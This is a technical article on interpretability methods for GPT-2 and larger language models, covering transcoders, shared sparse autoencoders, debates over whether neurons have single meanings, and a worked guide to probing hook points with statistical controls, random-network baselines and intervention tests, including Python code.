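An SAE on the MLP output has no access to the MLP's input, so it can describe what the MLP wrote but not what caused it. Like a neuron, a transcoder feature has an input direction and an output direction. The dot product of a block 2 feature's output direction and a block 6 feature's input direction estimates how strongly the first feature drives the second at the same token. This estimate leaves out layer norm and everything that passes through attention.

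This design compares depths more cleanly than Bloom's. Transcoders for blocks 1 and 6 would show what those two MLPs compute, whereas residual stream dictionaries at the same depths would mix this with the output of earlier parts of the model. But a transcoder only approximates the real MLP, and no feature accounts for its errors. Arora and colleagues count these errors among the main drawbacks of learned features. They also list splitting, where one feature breaks up into several narrower ones, and absorption, where a general feature fails to respond because a more specific one responds instead.

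### One dictionary for every layer

Bloom's 12 dictionaries contain almost 295,000 features altogether, and there is no simple way to tell whether a feature at layer 3 is the same as one at layer 6. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training a single SAE on the stream vectors from all layers, so that each feature has one direction throughout the network. Most of their analysis covers Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

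Over 10 million tokens, individual features were active at several layers. But for any single token, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer varied from one token to the next. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream carries information forward.

They measured this with the variance of the layer number. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 2 for one token and only at layer 8 for another, with equal strength. The variance is zero for each token separately but 9 for the two together, because each layer is 3 away from the average of 5. In the Pythia models, the variance over many tokens was about a hundred times the variance for one token.

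A feature may have a typical layer, but the layer at which it appears also depends on the text. This complicates any rule that assigns a kind of information to a depth. Perhaps the model can determine the meaning of some words immediately but needs several blocks to incorporate context for others, as with the negated words whose sentiment changes over the first few layers of GPT-2 small.

Features may seem short-lived for a single token partly because the SAE keeps only the 32 strongest for each vector. A feature with the same strength at layers 3 and 6 will be dropped at layer 6 if the blocks in between add enough stronger ones. Lawson and colleagues tested another explanation, that the stream's coordinate system drifts from layer to layer, by applying a learned correction for each layer. The results stayed much the same.

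In larger models, features were active at more layers, and the vectors at neighbouring layers were more similar. The choice of layer may therefore matter more in GPT-2 small than in the models that most newer papers study.

Lawson and colleagues also trained a shared dictionary for GPT-2 small, but it is a poor substitute for the real activations. Replacing the residual stream with the dictionary's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.76, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.1. The increase for Pythia-160M was 0.43. The worst of Bloom's separate dictionaries raised the loss by 0.27, though it had the advantage of more active features per token.

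### How few neurons a grammar task needs

All these dictionaries need training, and they all miss something. Neurons are already part of the model, so they need no extra training. The case for using them depends on whether a small number of neurons can account for what the model does, and whether people can understand those neurons.

Arora and colleagues compared units in Llama 3.1 8B, which has roughly 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. They tested subject–verb agreement in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked the units by their estimated influence on the choice between singular and plural verbs, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their average activations. A set of units that accounts for a behaviour in this way is called a circuit.

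They scored each circuit twice. Faithfulness is

(gap with only the circuit intact − gap with nothing intact) / (gap in the full model − gap with nothing intact),

where the gap is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb. If the gap is 5 in the full model, 1 with nothing intact and 4.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. Completeness uses the same formula for the opposite test, in which only the circuit is set to its averages. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

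Circuits made of hidden-layer activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the same MLP's output coordinates. The likely reason is the same one that gave raw coordinates low scores in Kearney's experiment. If grammatical number lies along a direction spread across thousands of output coordinates, a circuit has to keep a great many of them to preserve it. So `hook_post` is much better than the MLP output for reading individual values without training a dictionary.

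Whether neurons match SAE features depends on the method used to rank them. With integrated gradients, the older method, neurons needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features did. Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, which treats part of each nonlinearity as a constant when it estimates a unit's influence. In Llama's activation function x·σ(x), for example, it treats σ(x) as a fixed number. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neurons matched SAE features. The final tests ran on the unmodified model, so RelP can't have produced this result by distorting the model's behaviour.

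The comparison still depends on the quality of the SAE dictionaries. Arora and colleagues used SAEs with eight features per dimension, and better-trained ones might yield even smaller circuits. The grammar sentences also follow four simple templates, with 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs per template.

### Removing the weakest activations

Neurons could be a sparse basis for one grammar task but a dense one for ordinary text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire tested neurons on ordinary text in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026).

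They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is larger than GPT-2. Unlike GPT-2, it has gated MLPs and is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each block has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every token, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share to 12% for the same loss.

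The post also runs the test on 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, fixing the rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons must be kept. In four families of ordinary, single-MLP models, the share of neurons kept fell with model size, but the number kept per token rose. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

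The smallest Gemma 3 model is the most relevant to GPT-2. If 14,000 neurons are 37.9% of its total, it has about 37,000, close to GPT-2 small's 36,864. If GPT-2 small behaves similarly, it would need more than 1,000 of the 3,072 neurons in a typical layer on every token. This number is only a rough guide, because nobody in this dispute has reported the test for GPT-2 small and Gemma's MLPs are gated. Still, it makes the 92.2% figure a poor guide to small models.

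Sparse activity doesn't show that a neuron has only one meaning. Some early Pythia neurons are inactive on most text but respond to several unrelated two-word phrases. Superposition works best when features are rarely active, so a network that relied on it might also have sparsely active neurons.

Tigges and colleagues therefore tested meaning separately. They grouped each neuron's strong activations by the parts of the network that caused them and the parts that used them. Most neurons had a single group, or one group that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and a second model used these to judge whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

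Random text is an easy alternative, as the compound-word experiment showed. How useful 95% accuracy is also depends on how often the neuron fires. If a neuron fires in 1% of passages and the judge mislabels 5% of both firing and non-firing passages, the neuron will have fired in only about 16% of the passages the judge picks out.

A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron. Agents could also use the description to write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens. Both results are better evidence than the 95%, because a vague description probably wouldn't produce them. They concern activations roughly in the top or bottom 3% of each neuron's range, where Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence.

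### What a neuron writes

A neuron can respond to many things, but its output direction never changes. Its activation sets only the size and sign of what it adds. Shone and Dunlap (2026) built their case on this fact in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic.

The paper's opening example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron adds "John" in two cases that seem unrelated: when it activates for a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and when it activates for the author of one of the Gospels. An automated description of the neuron, based on when it activates, doesn't mention the name.

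*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the J-lens, which identifies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Shone and Dunlap used it to interpret what neurons add, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

The 1% figure concerns neurons adding two concepts at once, in a single case. Pythia's "prime factors" neuron had several meanings, but on different occasions, so the figure doesn't contradict the finding that early neurons respond to unrelated phrases. The J-lens may also suit some neurons better than others, because an early neuron that marks the second half of a phrase may be harder to put into words than a late neuron that promotes a name.

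Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This seems to conflict with Lawson and colleagues' finding that features are active at some layers and not others. Both findings can hold if directions keep their meanings while the set of active directions changes from layer to layer. This pattern would also explain why one dictionary can work for all layers of a Pythia model.

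For facts, they found that making a model give a wrong answer usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent something related to the fact. Balogh instead found that the highest-scoring neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 small were largely the same from one fact to the next. The studies differ in model, layer and method, so it's hard to tell which of these explains the different results.

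The sign of a neuron's activation complicates the move from these models to GPT-2. In a gated MLP, a neuron multiplies two values, one of which can be negative, so a neuron with output direction w can add a large amount of −w. Neuron 2760 adds "John" this way. GPT-2's GELU never returns anything below about −0.17, so its neurons can add a large amount of w but only a little −w.

### From 1.7% to 70% in GPT-2 XL

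One part of the new evidence comes from the GPT-2 family. In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. A model then simulated each neuron's activations from its explanation, and the team scored how well the simulation matched the real activations. According to Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), about 1.7% of the neurons, or roughly 5,200, counted as interpretable "by our most generous measure".

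Cammarata, now at Goodfire, has since re-examined GPT-2 XL with newer AI tools. Hindustan Times reports a new estimate that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way, which is too small to explain the difference from the earlier estimate. The weights of GPT-2 XL haven't changed since 2019, so the difference must come from the tools and the question asked.

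The 2023 study tested whether a short explanation predicts a neuron's activations, while the 2026 estimate concerns whether the neuron has one main meaning. A neuron can easily have one main meaning and still fail the 2023 test. Suppose its activation rises by 10 on the 1% of tokens that fit its meaning, and also varies unpredictably with a standard deviation of 2. The meaning accounts for a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 10² = 0.99, and the unpredictable part for 4, so even a perfect explanation of the meaning would explain only about 20% of the total variance.

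Better tools can also find explanations that GPT-4 missed in 2023. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that seemed to have unrelated functions. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, it was predicting that the next word would be "boat", which a tool that looks only at earlier words can't discover. We would need to score the new explanations with the old method to tell how much of the rise from 1.7% to 70% comes from better explanations and how much from an easier question.

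Many accounts of the essay compare the 1.7% with a third number, 90%. This is Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, another large gated model, and it counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About another 7% of the poles had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, a survey of the reactions, notes that this is not a like-for-like comparison. The model, the unit and the test all differ.

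Cammarata acknowledges how much the estimate depends on definitions. Counting weaker activations gives a neuron more meanings. The Titanic neuron, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The estimate also depends on whether one counts a neuron's top few percent of activations or all those above some fraction of its maximum.

The 70% estimate is also of limited use for choosing a layer, because a random sample of 500 neurons contains only about ten from each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. If 40% of neurons had one main meaning in the first quarter of the network and 80% did elsewhere, the overall share would still be 70%. The estimate is therefore compatible with early layers full of ambiguous neurons, which sparse probing found in Pythia.

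### Nanda's objections and the problem of completeness

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda first objects that Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of the examples still look like mixtures.

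Cammarata now describes a famous neuron in an image model as a detector of V shapes. Researchers long took this neuron as proof that networks combine unrelated things, because it responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The new description correctly predicts that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes lower its activation.

The second example is a language neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation, because each meaning develops from the previous one. The history makes the combination understandable, but someone who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" wouldn't predict "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that string. Whether this counts as one meaning or two depends on the definition, but anyone using the neuron as a detector has to treat it as two.

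Part of the disagreement is about why neurons have several meanings. Cammarata thinks related things end up together through generalisation, and that superposition is the wrong explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, agrees that neurons with several meanings don't prove superposition, and adds that SAEs can find interpretable features even without it. The thousands of features Bloom found in each layer of GPT-2 small are therefore not evidence that the model packs them into shared dimensions, though they may still be useful.

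Nanda also objects, according to Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does with no guarantee that they have found everything. A neuron might also combine with others to do something nobody would guess from its own description. In a harmless example from sparse probing, three Pythia neurons each respond to many phrases but together identify "social security", which accurate descriptions of the individual neurons would not reveal.

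According to *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, even the neurons most closely tied to a concept also respond to other concepts, but different concepts tend to produce activations in different ranges. If a neuron's activation is near 1 for one concept, near 4 for a second and near 8 for a third, a single cutoff can isolate the first or the third but not the second, and someone who looks only at the strongest activations will see only the third.

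The choice of text also matters. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that a main purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. A description that works on a standard collection of text may fail on other text, as happened with Pythia's neurons for two-word phrases.

These objections matter most when the aim is to understand a whole network. For the more modest aim of detecting one known property, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons directly with trained tools in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Without any training, they selected neurons in open-weight models by what activates them and what they add. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering,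 they did about as well as trained methods. If the same holds in GPT-2 small, a researcher with labelled examples of a tone or topic should start with a probe, and use single neurons when there are no labels or when the aim is to find out which part of an MLP is responsible.

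## A worked comparison of hook points in GPT-2 small

The experiments on syntax, tone and topic used different models, sites and tests, so their results are hard to compare directly. Anyone with a laptop can run a fairer comparison in GPT-2 small by training the same kind of linear probe for three properties at four sites in each of the 12 layers, for a total of 144 probes.

The sites are the residual stream leaving the block, the expansion layer before and after the GELU, and the MLP output. The table gives one possible choice of data.

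| Property | Texts | Labels | Vector the probe reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Penn Treebank sentences | 45 tags | Last token of the word |
| Sentiment | IMDb film reviews | Positive or negative | Average over the review |
| Topic | AG News articles | Four news categories | Average over the article |

GPT-2 often splits a word into several tokens, and only the activation at the last of these can reflect the whole word. Averaging makes individual words very informative, so the word-based baselines below matter most for sentiment and topic.

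### Recording the activations

This code records all 48 combinations of site and layer in one run of the model.

```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2", device="cpu")
model.enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)  # old hook names, original weights

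sites = ["hook_resid_post", "mlp.hook_pre", "mlp.hook_post", "hook_mlp_out"]
names = [f"blocks.{i}.{s}" for i in range(12) for s in sites]

@torch.no_grad()
def record(text):
    _, cache = model.run_with_cache(text, names_filter=names)
    return {n: cache[n][0] for n in names}           # one row per token

acts = record("The film was better than I expected.")
pre, post = acts["blocks.5.mlp.hook_pre"], acts["blocks.5.mlp.hook_post"]
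assert pre.shape[-1] == 3072
assert torch.allclose(F.gelu(pre, approximate="tanh"), post, atol=1e-4)
```

The last two lines check that the hooks are in the right places, because the TransformerLens documentation uses the old name `hook_mlp_in` for both the 768-number input of the MLP and the 3,072-number output of its first linear map. Researchers should also check whether the library has added an end-of-text token at the start, which would shift every part-of-speech label by one position.

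The library version also affects some recordings. Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the new loader keeps GPT-2's original weights, whereas the old one changed them by default. According to TransformerLens's guide *Migrating to TransformerLens 3*, the old loader folded layer norm's learned constants into the next weights and centred the weights that write to the residual stream. Neither step changes the model's predictions or the pre-GELU values. But centring removes the mean from every vector in the residual stream and every MLP output, so recordings from the two loaders don't match at those sites and shouldn't go into the same dataset.

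Storage can become a problem. At 32-bit precision each number takes 4 bytes, so a million tokens take about 3.1 GB per layer at width 768 and 12.3 GB at width 3,072. All four sites in all 12 layers would take about 369 GB. The sweep needs much less because it can average each review or article as soon as the model has processed it. One averaged text takes 0.37 MB across all 48 combinations of site and layer, so 6,000 texts take about 2.2 GB. For part of speech, 20,000 sampled words take about 7.4 GB.

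### Sampling error and the choice of layer

If a probe has true accuracy p, its measured accuracy on n independent test examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 500 examples and 80% accuracy, that is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 3.5 points on either side. Gaps of one or two points between layers, which are common in published layer curves, are too small to rank the layers at this sample size.

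Testing two probes on the same n examples makes the comparison more precise, because only the examples on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If the first probe alone is right on b examples and the second alone is right on c, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. When the probes disagree on 10% of examples, detecting a one-percentage-point gap at two standard errors takes about 4,000 test examples.

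Searching for the best layer also inflates its score. Suppose all 48 probes for sentiment had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent. The best of them would score about 84% on 500 examples. Probes on neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller but not zero. The remedy is to choose the site, layer and probe settings on validation data, then report the accuracy of that one choice on test data.

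*Reasoning Theater* (2026) may contain an example of this inflation. It trained probes on random labels and tested whether they could predict DeepSeek-R1's answers to multiple-choice questions. The best layer scored 28.2%, compared with about 25% for guessing among four answers.

Training and test data should be split by document, not by individual example. Reviews of one film mention the same actors and characters, so a probe can learn that a particular name goes with bad reviews and appear to have found a general sentiment direction. All the reviews of a film should therefore go on the same side of the split, as should all the words of a treebank document and all the copies of a news story. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), for example, groups its cross-validation folds by passage.

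Random labels can reveal a leak between the training and test sets. If we give each film one random label, shared by all its reviews, a probe trained to predict those labels should do no better than guessing on a sound split. If it does better, it is identifying films that appear on both sides of the split.

### Baselines from the words alone

Comparing each block with two baselines helps avoid crediting it with information that comes from the words alone. The first is a classifier on word counts, usually weighted by TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words found in few texts. The second is the same linear probe on GPT-2's averaged token embeddings. For part of speech, the word-count classifier is replaced by a baseline that gives every word its most frequent tag in the training data.

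For one of its tasks, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires a probe on the model's activations to beat TF-IDF by at least 10 points. A fixed margin doesn't suit every property. If TF-IDF already classifies 92% of news articles correctly, no probe could pass. Reporting the gap with its standard error is better.

### Control labels and memorised words

A probe can also reach high accuracy on part of speech by learning a tag for each word instead of reading a tag the model has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every distinct word a fixed random tag, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones.

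The table shows their results for ELMo, an older language model with two recurrent layers. The untrained version kept ELMo's trained word vectors but passed them through a recurrent layer with random weights.

| Probe | Vectors | Real tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Layer 1 | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | Layer 1 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| Linear | Layer 2 | 96.6% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained | 96.3% | 20.6 |

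The neural network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe but far better at memorising random tags, which is a good reason to use linear probes in the sweep. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which helps the probe there, so its higher accuracy may not mean that layer 1 represents parts of speech better. The same effect could mislead us into thinking that GPT-2 represents syntax mainly in an early layer.

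*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy for the control is pure memorisation. The real and control tasks therefore differ in more than whether the model encodes the answer.

Control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran the test on the last layer of GPT-2 small. A logistic regression probe scored 89.6% on real tags and 48.8% on random ones. When they replaced GPT-2's weights with random values, the same probe scored 35.8% on the random tags. Selectivity is therefore most useful as a warning that two layers differ in how easily a probe can recognise words, not as a replacement for accuracy.

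*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers another measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that memorises many words needs more bits, even if it ends up just as accurate as one that doesn't.

Assigning random tags to words doesn't work as a control for sentiment or topic, because those labels apply to a whole text. Shuffled labels can be used instead, but they show less. A probe trained on random labels and tested on real ones, as in *Reasoning Theater*, should fail however powerful it is, because it never learned the task. Its failure therefore doesn't show that the real probe only read out the model's answer rather than learning the task itself.

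### What an untrained GPT-2 can do

The next control is to run the whole sweep on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Without it, a researcher might think training produced results that come from the architecture and the text.

For GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues found a large gap between the trained and random networks on part of speech. The logistic probe scored 89.6% on the trained network and 38.8% on the random one, while always guessing the most common tag scored 12.6%. On coreference, the trained network scored 81.2%, only 2.9 points above the 78.3% scored by both the random network and always guessing the most common answer.

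Random networks can do well on sentiment too. In *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023), which used GPT-2 as a case study, sentiment probes on random networks averaged 57.8% and reached as high as 76%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead fish. The test probes the trained network and B random copies, then computes

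p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

The smallest possible p-value is 1/21 (about 0.048) with 20 random copies and 1/101 (about 0.0099) with 100. If the researcher chose the best layer of the trained network, the comparison is biased in that network's favour unless they also choose the best layer of each random copy in the same way.

The paper applied the test to BERT with 100 random copies. For sentiment, every trained layer easily beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For part of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers may still carry part-of-speech information, since much of it comes from the words themselves and survives a pass through random blocks.

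What a random baseline tests depends on which weights the researcher randomises. ELMo's untrained version reached 96.3% on part of speech partly because it kept the trained word vectors, while Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that probes on random networks were about as accurate as probes on those networks' embeddings, so the probes were mostly recognising words. Randomising all of GPT-2 tests whether training helped at all, but randomising only the blocks and keeping the trained embeddings is a better test of whether the trained blocks add anything.

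### Equal capacity at 768 and 3,072 numbers

A sentiment probe has 768 weights on the residual stream and 3,072 on the expansion layer. With 2,000 training reviews, a probe on 3,072 independently varying numbers can fit any set of labels perfectly, while a probe on 768 usually can't. The expansion layer could therefore score higher than the residual stream because its probe is more flexible, or lower because that probe overfits.

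The pre-GELU site is a useful check because the widening alone gives a linear probe no new information. If a probe there does much better or worse than one on the layer-normed stream just before the MLP, the difference probably comes from how the probes were trained. A gap between the pre-GELU and post-GELU sites may come from the GELU, but a probe can also fit noise more easily at the post-GELU site.

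Hewitt and Liang limited the rank of their probes' weight matrix to ten, which lowered accuracy on real tags only from 97.2% to 97.0% and raised selectivity from 26 to 33. This limit doesn't fully equalise probe size across the sites. With 45 tags, a probe still has 10 × (768 + 45) = 8,130 weights at the narrow sites and 10 × (3,072 + 45) = 31,170 at the wide ones.

A simpler approach is to standardise every coordinate, reduce each site to the same number of principal components (say 256), and train the same probe on them. The standardisation and principal components are computed from training data only. Principal components keep the directions with the most variance, which may not be the ones that matter for sentiment, so the full-width probes are worth running too, with regularisation strength chosen separately for each probe on validation data. A single fixed strength would affect layers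 differently because the residual stream's vectors grow with depth.

### An example with invented scores

The scores below are illustrative. They show how the controls could change the reading of a sweep for topic with 500 test articles.

| Input to the probe | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 85.0% | 84.6% |
| Averaged embeddings | 84.2% | 84.0% |
| Trained embeddings, random blocks, best layer | 82.4% | 81.8% |
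| Post-GELU, layer 2 | 87.0% | 86.8% |
| Residual stream, layer 7 | 89.2% | 87.0% |
| Residual stream, layer 9 | 88.6% | 87.6% |

Layer 7 scored highest on the validation data, so its test accuracy of 87.0% is the result to report, even though layer 9 did better on the test. Layer 7 beats word counts by 2.4 points, or 12 articles. If the two classifiers disagree on 60 articles, the standard error of that gap is about 1.5 points, so the improvement could easily be luck. The middle-layer stream beats the early expansion layer by only one article, so the test data don't support the claim that topic is in the middle layers, although the validation scores alone might suggest it.

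### Probes on sparse autoencoder features

Probes can also be trained on the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of the raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. For each task they trained several kinds of probe, chose the best on validation data and measured it on test data. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes included.

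With plenty of balanced training data, SAE probes had the best validation scores in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them to the available options slightly lowered average test performance. Adding them didn't help when training data were scarce or unbalanced either. In direct comparisons, SAE probes did no better than logistic regression on raw activations when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when test texts differed from training texts. Raw activations are therefore the sensible default, though these results come from a 9-billion-parameter model and may not hold exactly for GPT-2 small.

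SAEs may still help with understanding what a layer contains, but two problems make them a poor basis for ranking layers. The first is that they can score well on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on normal and randomised Pythia models. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge which tokens activated the feature. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones, and reconstruction quality was similar. The gap was clearer in the smallest models, which is mildly reassuring for GPT-2 small.

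Features of random networks are easy to describe because many respond to just one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature responds using the entropy of its activations across tokens. A feature active on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose with depth in trained models but not in random ones, so it is more useful for comparing layers than the share of features with a good description.

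### Massive activations in GPT-2

The second hazard comes from massive activations, extremely large values in a few coordinates, often at particular tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component accounts for 97% of the variance in GPT-2's residual stream after block 6.

An SAE can thus score well by reconstructing only the dominant direction, which holds 97% of the variance. If it reconstructs that direction perfectly, all of its error falls in the remaining 3%, so the unexplained share of variance there is 1/(1 − 0.97), or about 33, times the overall unexplained share. The GPT-2 SAEs explained 99.6% of the total variance but missed about 14% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

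The dominant direction also distorts the ranking of features. Suppose an activation is (100, 0). One feature along (1, 0) can reproduce it, but so can two features along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activation of 62.5, because their sideways parts cancel. Removing one of the two leaves (50, ±37.5), which has a sideways component that the real activation lacks. This error makes the model's predictions worse, so the removed feature looks important.

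Something like this happens in GPT-2, where Delisle and Tan trained SAEs from different random starting points and found that 47 of the 50 most important features in one had no match in another. They fixed most of the problem by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction. Penalizing activation size also worked, since the single feature needs a total activation of 100, compared with 125 for the pair. Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries use such a penalty, which should make them less prone to this instability.

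Across four classification tasks, including sentiment and news topics, probes on the corrected features differed from probes on the standard ones by less than one point on average. Massive activations still matter for raw averages. If the first token's vector is 3,000 units long and the other 99 tokens' vectors are about 100 (illustrative numbers), the first token contributes 30 units to the average, possibly more than all the differences between reviews. Leaving out the first token is a simple precaution, but it removed the dominance of the main direction in Llama-3.1-8B and not in Qwen-2.5-7B, so researchers should check the variance again afterwards.

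### Testing the chosen site with an intervention

The last step tests whether GPT-2 uses what the probe found. Sentiment is the easiest case because a single direction separates its two classes. The code below sets each token's value along a direction `u` to its average, or makes a change of the same length along another direction `r`.

```python
def shift(u, mu, r):                  # u and r have length 1; mu is the mean activation
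    def hook_fn(x, hook):
        c = (x - mu) @ u              # the token's value along u, relative to the mean
        return x - c[..., None] * r
    return hook_fn

site = "blocks.7.hook_resid_post"
ablated = model.run_with_hooks(text, fwd_hooks=[(site, shift(u, mu, u))])
control = model.run_with_hooks(text, fwd_hooks=[(site, shift(u, mu, r))])
```

If the probe was trained on standardised inputs, dividing each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation gives a direction in the original activations. The difference between the average positive and negative vectors is also worth testing, because it often works better for interventions than the probe's direction. A suitable measure of an intervention's effect is the change in the gap between GPT-2's scores for "great" and "terrible" at the end of a film review.

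A random direction drawn uniformly from all 768 dimensions is too weak a baseline. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, changed the residual stream entering block 6 of GPT-2 small and measured how much the next-word probabilities moved. Uniformly drawn directions had less effect than directions that followed the natural variation of the activations.

Their better baseline is the difference between two random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as real activations. Neither vector should be the activation under test, because subtracting that activation also removes some of its content, which has a large effect of its own. SAE reconstruction errors had seemed to damage GPT-2's predictions far more than random changes of the same length, but the damage was generally close to that caused by this baseline.

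Estimating the covariance takes many activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) used 32,000. The estimate should leave out tokens with massive activations, because if they put 97% of the variance in one direction, most of the random directions will point almost along it.

Suppose removing the sentiment direction narrows the gap between "great" and "terrible" by 1.2, while removing random directions narrows it by an average of 0.1 if they are drawn uniformly and 0.9 if they are covariance-matched (illustrative numbers). The sentiment direction's effect is then 12 times the uniform average but only a third larger than the covariance-matched average. The spread over many random directions may show that even that difference is due to chance.

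A probe can succeed at a hook point where ablation has no effect. GPT-2 may not use the information there, or it may have a second copy elsewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which a network copies an input X, which is 0 or 1, to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Setting A to 0 never changes the output, because B still holds the input. But setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, which shows that the network does use A.

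A researcher who finds no effect from ablation should therefore also patch in the value from a review with the opposite sentiment. If that has no effect either, changing several layers or tokens at once may reveal other copies of the information. A null result at `hook_mlp_out` is especially weak evidence, because earlier blocks may already have written the same information to the residual stream.

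A probe can also perform poorly at a site where the intervention has a strong effect. If covariance-matched changes of the same length have a similar effect, the intervention has probably damaged the model's predictions in general. If they don't, the site may hold information that isn't linearly readable, or that the probe had too few training examples to find.
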